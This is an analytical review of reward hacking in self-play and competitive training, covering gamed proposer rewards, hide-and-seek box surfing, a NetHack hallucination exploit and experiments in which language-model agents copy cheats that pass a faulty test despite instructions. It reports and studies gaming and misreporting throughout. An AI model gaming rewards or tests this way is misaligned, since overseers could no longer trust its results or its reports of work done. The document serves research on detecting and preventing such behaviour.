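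Over 100 rounds, the solver earned substantial rewards while giving hardly any exact answers. The last column shows the system's measure of learnability, $1 - 2|\bar{a} - 0.5|$, calculated from the mean reward $\bar{a}$.

| What the solver had to work out | Mean reward | Exact answers | Apparent learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later motion | 0.373 | 0% | 0.75 |
| Starting conditions | 0.664 | 6.6% | 0.67 |
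| A physical parameter | 0.787 | 5.4% | 0.43 |

The solver had learned stock answers. It gave a starting velocity of zero 746 times and picked the middle value from the list of possible parameters 145 times. The simulator worked correctly, but the reward was flawed because it gave credit for wrong answers. This flaw also distorted the choice of problems, because questions the solver always got wrong looked well matched to its ability.

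The final version of PhysEvolve uses multiple-choice questions with one exact answer, which the simulator determines. It also reruns some scenes with an object removed to create questions about what would have happened without it. Accuracy on questions about thrown objects rose from 46.1% to 54.9%, whereas it had barely changed, at 45.9%, in the earlier version with partial credit.

Exact marking may not explain much of that improvement. When Hu and colleagues removed the paired simulations but kept the multiple-choice questions, overall accuracy was 51.4% on one benchmark and 37.3% on another, compared with 55.8% and 37.4% for the version with partial credit.

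Multiple choice can also make questions that the solver cannot answer look partly solvable. PhysEvolve selects question types partly by $4\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})$, where $\bar{a}$ is the solver's accuracy. With four options, blind guessing gives 25% accuracy, so a question type that the solver cannot answer still gets three-quarters of the maximum weight.

### Filtering out invalid problems

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Self-Play*, warn that a proposer rewarded for medium difficulty often writes ill-posed or unsolvable problems. Their system therefore gives the proposer no reward for a problem that fails a validity check. It also supplies the proposer with *skills*, which are reusable packages of instructions, examples and automatic checks for particular kinds of problem.

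They tested this on tool use, where a model has to call the right software function with the right inputs. A problem written with a skill had to have the correct format, pass the skill's checks, and have a reference answer that matched the most common of the solver's ten answers. One model's average score rose from 60.2% to 66.7%, compared with 64.1% after ordinary self-play. A weaker model's score rose from 20.7% to 63.6%, but only to 20.8% with ordinary self-play, because the model couldn't write valid problems on its own. Skills guide the writing of problems as well as the checking, so the gains can't be attributed to the filter alone.

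A validity filter is hard to game on the property it measures, but valid problems can still be useless. The theorems full of "or" and the one-line bugs were all valid, and the scrambling program would also pass a test that runs it twice. Strict filtering also does not give the proposer new ideas. Late in Pu and colleagues' strictly filtered run, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the training data, and the solver stopped improving.

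Checking answers by majority vote is less reliable than running code. The proposer and solver start as copies of the same model, so they may share a mistake, and a wrong answer would then win the vote. Voting would also filter out correct problems that the solver usually gets wrong, even though those problems might be good practice.

*Explorer-Zero* has the proposer carry out the task first and saves the resulting state of the environment as the solver's target, rather than relying on a claimed answer. This shows that the target is reachable, but the proposer could still describe it vaguely. If the solver had to guess which of two states the proposer meant, it would succeed about half the time, and the problem would earn the full reward for difficulty.

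### Judging the quality of problems

A judge can reject problems that are valid but pointless, as the guide did in Lean, but it can reliably catch only the faults its instructions describe. Bailey and colleagues wrote the guide's instructions after a long trial run in which they repeatedly looked for flaws in the proposer's problems and told the guide to penalize them.

Their scoring also leaves a gap. A theorem unrelated to the target can earn 1 point for relevance, 2 for simplicity and 1 for having no redundant assumptions, a total of 4. A directly useful theorem with the same tidy form scores 7. If the solver proves the unrelated theorem once in eight attempts and the useful one in four, the proposer's rewards are

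$$\tfrac{7}{8} \times 4 = 3.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} \times 7 = 3.5$$

The proposer therefore gains nothing by choosing the useful theorem. The guide's average score stayed high throughout training, so there is no sign that the proposer found this gap.

Model judges make mistakes that a proposer could learn to exploit. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 150 examples where length, formatting or tone could mislead a judge. The models' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54% without a scoring guide and from 64% to 84% with one. A proposer trained against a frozen judge, much like an adversarial policy trained against a frozen opponent, can keep searching until it finds something the judge overrates.

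Letting the judge learn creates a different risk. In *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a tool-use system, the current solver rates how well each problem's reference answer fits the request. The solver also trains on the proposer's problems, so bad problems could gradually make it a worse judge.

### Paying for improvement in the solver

The most direct remedy is to pay the proposer only when its problems make the solver better. A method called SOAR trains a copy of the solver on a group of new problems, then tests the copy on separate reference problems. The reward for the group is

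$$R = \text{accuracy after training} - \text{accuracy before training}$$

Padding an easy theorem should earn little reward under this rule, because practising on the padded theorem would not improve the solver's results on other problems. The scrambling program should earn no reward on average.

*CompassPlay* reports that a reconstruction of SOAR needed 16 extra training runs for each step. Twenty steps took 109 GPU-hours, compared with 95 for 200 steps of CompassPlay's own method. The reconstruction gave the same reward to all 64 problems in a group, so a useless problem could be rewarded because of good problems in its group.

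CompassPlay estimates improvement more cheaply. For each new problem with a verified solution, it calculates a *gradient*, which gives the direction in which to change the solver's internal numbers to make that solution more likely. It does the same for reference problems and rewards the proposer for the similarity between the two directions:

$$r = \cos(g_{\text{new}}, g_{\text{ref}})$$

A value near 1 suggests that practising on the new problem would help with the reference problems. In the coding experiments, the reference problems were 32 maths problems that the proposer never saw. Average accuracy was 58.4% on coding and 50.4% on maths, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% for the *Absolute Zero* reward, with three runs of each. On maths, the *Absolute Zero* reward did no better than a single run without proposer training, which scored 48.0%.

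In Lean, the proposer learned to game the CompassPlay reward. The reference was the solver's proof of a theorem the proposer could see, so copying that theorem was the easiest way to match the gradient. By round 75, 96% of the eligible problems were near-copies. In an earlier check, 77.5% were the same theorem with only the names changed.

To discourage copying, CompassPlay multiplied the reward by $1 - J$, where $J$ is the number of distinct symbols the two statements share, divided by the number that appear in either. Near-copies fell below 0.5%. CompassPlay proved as many theorems in 93 rounds as a system whose proposer was rewarded for difficulty proved in 150, and used 40% fewer GPU-hours to do so. By round 150, CompassPlay had proved 2,031 theorems and the other system 2,010. Each system was run once.

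Padding could weaken this correction too. If a proposer copied a statement with 30 distinct symbols and added 30 irrelevant ones, $J$ would fall from 1 to 0.5 and the copy would receive half of its gradient score instead of none. The extra clauses might change the gradient enough, though, that padding would not raise the score.

Measured improvement on hidden problems is probably the hardest of these rewards to game, because the proposer has to change what the solver can do. But a proposer could specialize in a small, fixed reference set and teach the solver little else. The SOAR reconstruction reduced this risk by drawing a new set of 92 reference problems at each step. With only 92 problems, one extra correct answer raises measured accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so some useless groups will earn a reward by luck.

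## Does competition make loophole discovery more likely?

Seekers began box surfing only after hiders had learned to keep ramps away from their forts. Competition may have led them to the flaw, but they had also been training for a very long time, and perhaps any agent would have found it eventually. The claim that competition led to the discovery is easier to test when broken into steps.

### The argument in four premises

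1. Opponents keep removing easy wins.
2. An agent that loses an easy win has a new incentive to search for another.
3. A longer and wider search reaches rarer flaws.
4. Some flaws beat every legitimate reply, so opponents cannot take them away.

If all four premises hold, agents that compete should discover more environment exploits than agents that train alone. The third premise applies to any search, including a lone agent's. Competition matters only if a lone agent would stop searching sooner, so the argument depends mostly on the first two premises.

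### When opponents take away easy wins

Hide-and-seek fits well with the first premise, that opponents keep pushing each other to find new strategies. Hiders built forts to escape the chase, seekers used ramps to get over the forts, and hiders then locked the ramps away. But competition doesn't always produce new strategies, because agents in an autocurriculum can also cycle through old ones.

Opponents can also remove too much of an agent's reward. A seeker outside a sealed fort would benefit from finding another way in, but its reward doesn't indicate where to look. The second premise therefore holds best when an agent still wins some of the time.

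The clearest test of that premise involved no learning opponent. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained attackers to score against the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the ice hockey video game NHL 26. They first ran the training 20 times with different random seeds. Nine runs ended with the attackers taking a snap shot from the left of the goal, and eleven with a backhand from the right.

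They then trained a series of new attackers. Each got no reward for a shot if an earlier attacker had settled on one of the same type within two metres of it. Two such series found both of the original tricks and eight more. When the team first tried the method, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found.

This supports the second premise, but a change to the reward prompted the tricks, whereas the argument expects an opponent to prompt them. The tricks also exploited weaknesses in the goalie rather than in the simulated physics, so they are closer to adversarial policies than to box surfing.

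Language models also use loopholes more often when a task is harder to solve legitimately. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in text games and automatically logged each use. When they made three single-player puzzles harder by allowing fewer guesses, adding disks or shuffling the tiles more, most models exploited the flaws more often. But in two-player games, telling a model that its opponent was very weak or very capable made little difference. The models' weights never changed, so these results concern the incentive to use a loophole, not how training would affect behavior given that incentive.

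### How long a search has to be

The formula $1 - (1-p)^n$ applies to agents searching for an exploit as well as to designers watching for one. If we assume that $p$, the chance of the exploit turning up in any one episode, is always 1 in 100 million, then the chance of it turning up at least once is about 22% after 25 million episodes, when hiders began building forts, and about 98% after 380 million, when seekers began surfing. The formula doesn't include opponents, so an agent that trained alone for 380 million episodes would have the same 98% chance.

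The chance of discovering an exploit changes during training. It rises as agents acquire useful skills, as happened before box surfing, and can fall as a policy settles into habits and becomes less random. It also depends on the opponents' behaviour, since seekers cannot surf on a box that the hiders have locked.

The episodes are also not independent. Thousands of arenas run in parallel with the same policy, so an action that the policy never tries will be missing from all of them. An agent may also stumble on a trick without learning it. In hide-and-seek, each small adjustment to the network averaged over 64,000 ten-step fragments of play, equivalent to as many as 2,700 full episodes, so a single lucky ride would hardly have affected the average.

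The quality of a search can matter as much as its length. Dharna and colleagues describe a case from NetHack, a single-player dungeon game, where an agent had to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. Klissarov and colleagues gave their agent extra rewards based on a language model's estimates of progress, and it succeeded 40% of the time, which no earlier method had managed.

The agent had stayed on the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which made it hallucinate, so the monsters around it kept changing appearance. When one next to it happened to look like the Oracle, the scoring program counted the task as complete. Strictly speaking, this is a reward flaw, because the hallucination worked as the game's makers intended. The agent found this exploit without an opponent. Earlier agents had not found it, and the researchers suspect that the extra rewards led theirs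 to explore more deeply.

Using several agents can widen a search even if they cooperate. According to the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), two cooperating agents rewarded for curiosity covered more of a 3D game than one did. Multi-agent training may turn up odd behaviour partly because more agents try more combinations of things.

### Flaws that opponents cannot answer

The fourth premise is true of at least some flaws. The seekers could not counter hiders who fled across the unbounded arena, and they would also be unable to counter hiders who pushed both ramps out through the wall.

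But this premise concerns which exploits last, not how many of them agents discover. Opponents can learn to counter some exploits and not others, so competition can eliminate exploits that a lone agent could keep using. Hiders learned to stop box surfing by locking the boxes, at least when they had enough time. A seeker training alone against a fort that never changed could have kept surfing indefinitely. Competition might therefore lead agents to discover more exploits but leave fewer in use when training ends.

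An exploit that opponents can't counter can also end the search early, because neither side gains by trying something new. OpenAI's researchers had to close off that escape before the later strategies could develop. In this respect the fourth premise works against the first, since opponents who can't counter an exploit can't keep removing wins.

### What the hide-and-seek comparisons measure

Baker and colleagues varied how much the arena changed between episodes, keeping the batch size the same. The table shows how many of the six stages of strategy the agents reached.

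| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

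Baker and colleagues conclude that randomisation helps new strategies emerge, but their results suggest a narrower conclusion. Every setting with walls reached all six stages, even with one agent per team and a fixed set of boxes. Progress stopped early only without walls, and varying the team sizes then recovered some of the lost progress. Walls give hiders something to build against, so their effect may have little to do with randomness.

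The table is also a poor guide to exploits. Only one of the six stages, box surfing, depends on a flaw in the environment, and a setting with fewer stages can produce behaviour that looks more like an exploit. In two of the three settings that stopped at stage 2, the hiders ran away using boxes as movable shields, and Baker and colleagues list a very similar behaviour as an exploit of the environment.

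The amount of data per update also mattered. Halving the default batch of 64,000 fragments hardly changed the number of episodes needed to reach ramp defence. Baker and colleagues write that training "never converged" with batches of 16,000 or 8,000. OpenAI writes more cautiously in its blog post that those runs did not reach ramp defence in the allotted number of episodes. Training also stalled at ramp use when the critic could see only what the agents saw.

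Competition alone was not enough to move agents through the stages in these comparisons. Because both teams kept learning in every case, the comparisons cannot show what would have happened without competition.

One comparison did remove the competition. Baker and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone, rewarding them for reaching situations they had rarely been in. An agent that had now been in a situation $N$ times received

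$$r = \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

so the first visit was worth ten times as much as the hundredth. The result depended on what counted as a situation. When only the positions of the boxes counted, a single agent moved around a lot and shifted the boxes often. When the boxes' rotation and velocity counted too, it moved them much less, and agents rewarded for novelty in everything they observed had less still to do with them. A second method, which rewards agents for observations that a neural network predicts badly, did slightly better than counting in that last case.

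OpenAI concluded that competition produces more recognisable behaviour, such as building shelters, while curious agents push objects around without any obvious purpose. That may be right, but the comparison provides little evidence about loopholes, because the researchers measured how far agents and boxes moved, in three runs of each version, and did not count exploits. The curious agents had no game to win, so riding a box would have gained them nothing except novelty. For four of the five transfer tests, the researchers trained these agents in arenas without ramps, where they could not have discovered the ramp tricks.

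### Exploits without a learning opponent

Agents trained without opponents do find flaws. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) built a small game level at the video game company Electronic Arts and deliberately left one wall without collision detection, so that a player could walk through it. A scripted tester that followed a precomputed map of walkable routes never found the shortcut. A learning agent rewarded for getting closer to its goals found it and made it part of its usual route. The agent reached 80% of its maximum reward after about 88 million frames.

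This flaw was easy to find because the wall stood between the agent and its goals, and ordinary progress led the agent towards it. Box surfing is much harder to find by chance. The experiment proves that agents can find exploits without competition, but it doesn't show whether competition helps them find rare ones.

Published anecdotes can't settle that either. Dharna and colleagues collected six accounts of AI systems that exploited weaknesses in their environments, and only hide-and-seek involved opponents that were learning. They chose the accounts for being surprising, and nobody has counted the competitive and solitary training runs in which nothing odd happened, so one in six shouldn't be read as a rate. The same selection affects the argument that competition makes exploits more likely, since hide-and-seek is famous largely because of its exploits.

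### Copying is different from competing

Agents in a group can also copy exploits from one another, so a trick may spread through a whole population because one agent found it and the rest copied it, not because of competition. In hide-and-seek, all the agents shared one network, so whatever training reinforced in one seeker automatically became available to the others.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 language-model agents to study copying among agents that had no reason to compete. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to write code for particular test inputs and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could cheat by returning the wrong answer that the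 faulty test expected.

In the team experiments, agents could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted. The record usually labelled each submission as accepted or rejected, depending on whether it passed the visible tests. The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments.

| Setting | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
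| Team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| Team, with an accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| Network, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| Network, with at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

The last two rows come from 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and left all submissions unlabelled. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. On the second, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

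Part of the gap between 94% and 4% could reflect differences between problems, because some may make every agent on a team more likely to cheat. Vaid dealt with this in other experiments by planting the records. Adding one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The starting rate was probably high because the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate test, that sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat.

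Agents were influenced both by whether a cheat had been accepted and by seeing a method that worked. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat. The choice of model mattered even more, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

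One of Vaid's results bears on the second premise. Agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test cheated 14% of the time, compared with 0% for agents that saw an empty record. Even without a rival, seeing honest attempts fail seems to have been enough to make some agents look for another way to pass.

These experiments measure how an exploit spreads much better than how agents discover it. Returning the expected wrong answer is an obvious trick, so the agents needed willingness to use it more than a long search to find it. The same is true of *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), which first trained individual coding models with a test program that could be fooled, then used such agents as sources of cheating. According to Vaid, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats in that study far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a model's resistance in one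 setting may not hold in another.

Competitive pressure can also change behaviour in ways that don't involve a loophole. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), language models that were explicitly told to compete became more boastful, inflammatory and aggressive than models in an ordinary debate. The paper makes a proper comparison with and without competition, but it did not measure whether the models looked for flaws in the rules.

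### An experiment that would decide it

The closest existing design comes from research on evolution. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) used Avida, a simulated world of computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. Host programs obtained resources by performing logic functions, the hardest of which took five basic operations. A parasite could infect any host that shared at least one of its functions, and then took 80% of the host's computing time. Harder functions earned no extra resources, so the main advantage of acquiring one was escape from parasites.

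Host populations acquired the hardest function in 17 of 50 runs with parasites that evolved alongside them, and in none of 50 runs without parasites. Other runs used either parasites frozen as they had been halfway through an earlier run, or parasites that repeated the changes recorded in an earlier run without reacting to the current hosts. Both produced hosts of intermediate complexity. The parasites' ability to respond to the hosts therefore had an effect beyond that of their presence, variety and change over time.

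Two further results limit this conclusion. When the researchers pitted one host type at a time against one parasite type, hosts became no more complex than they did without parasites. A whole population of parasites could still infect older kinds of host, which stopped hosts from returning to functions they had abandoned, but a single line of parasites was under less pressure to keep that ability. Opponents may therefore need to remain able to beat old strategies to drive a search forward. In an earlier study without parasites, 23 of 50 populations acquired the hardest function when simpler ones also earned rewards that rose with difficulty, so well-chosen rewards can apparently work at least as well as an opponent.

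Real organisms show a similar pattern. The review *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* describes an experiment by Paterson and colleagues with viruses that infect bacteria. The viruses' genes changed faster when the bacteria could also evolve than when the researchers kept supplying bacteria of the original type. Neither this experiment nor the Avida one concerns loopholes, because Avida's logic functions were a legitimate part of its world and faster genetic change is not the same as finding a flaw.

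Researchers could test whether competition makes agents more likely to discover exploits by planting flaws in a simulator and training agents in that same simulator under several conditions. A version of hide-and-seek would be suitable, and the researchers would study the seekers.

| Condition | What the seekers face | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Learning opponents | Hiders that keep training | The full effect of competition |
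| Fixed opponents | Hiders saved from a finished run | A hard game that does not change |
| No opponents | A target inside a ready-built fort | Search on its own |
| No opponents, with rewards withdrawn | The same fort, but tricks already found stop paying | The loss of easy wins, without a rival |

The first three conditions address the question directly. The fourth uses the method of Fuchs and colleagues to check whether opponents matter only because they remove easy wins.

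The flaws should vary in how easy they are to find, and opponents should be able to counter only some of them. As in the text games, software could log every use. It should record separately when an agent first triggers a flaw, when it starts using it regularly and whether it still does so at the end. Box surfing would then count as a discovery even if hiders later learned to stop it. Hiders and seekers would also need separate networks, so that neither side could learn an exploit from the other's training.

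It is hard to equalize computing across conditions because training the opponents also takes computing. If each condition gets the same total, seekers with learning opponents get less training themselves. If the seekers all get the same amount of training, the condition with learning opponents uses more computing. Researchers would have to report both comparisons.

Researchers would also need many more runs than the three behind the hide-and-seek results. If two conditions had three runs each and agents found a flaw in three of the six, all three discoveries would fall in the same condition one time in ten even if the conditions made no difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the discovery rate from 25% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 58 runs per condition. At roughly four days a run, the time OpenAI's agents took to start surfing,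 the first three conditions would take nearly two years if run one after another, so a smaller and faster simulator would be essential.

Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, though some studies have done parts of it. Bergdahl and colleagues planted a flaw and trained agents without opponents, while Fuchs and colleagues used a fixed opponent. Roth and colleagues planted flaws in both single-player and two-player games, but the flaws differed. In the single-player games, models read a hidden solution in an average of 12.7% of trials and used a bug in the game's code in 34.8%. In the two-player games, they read the opponent's instructions in 17.5% and edited them in 3.8%. The single-player and two-player rates can't be compared, because some of the flaws may have been easier to find or more useful.

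If seekers with learning opponents found more of the rare flaws than seekers in the other conditions, competition would be the cause. If seekers without opponents found just as many once their old strategies stopped working, the cause would be the loss of those strategies, and any training method that repeatedly makes successful strategies fail should carry the same risk.
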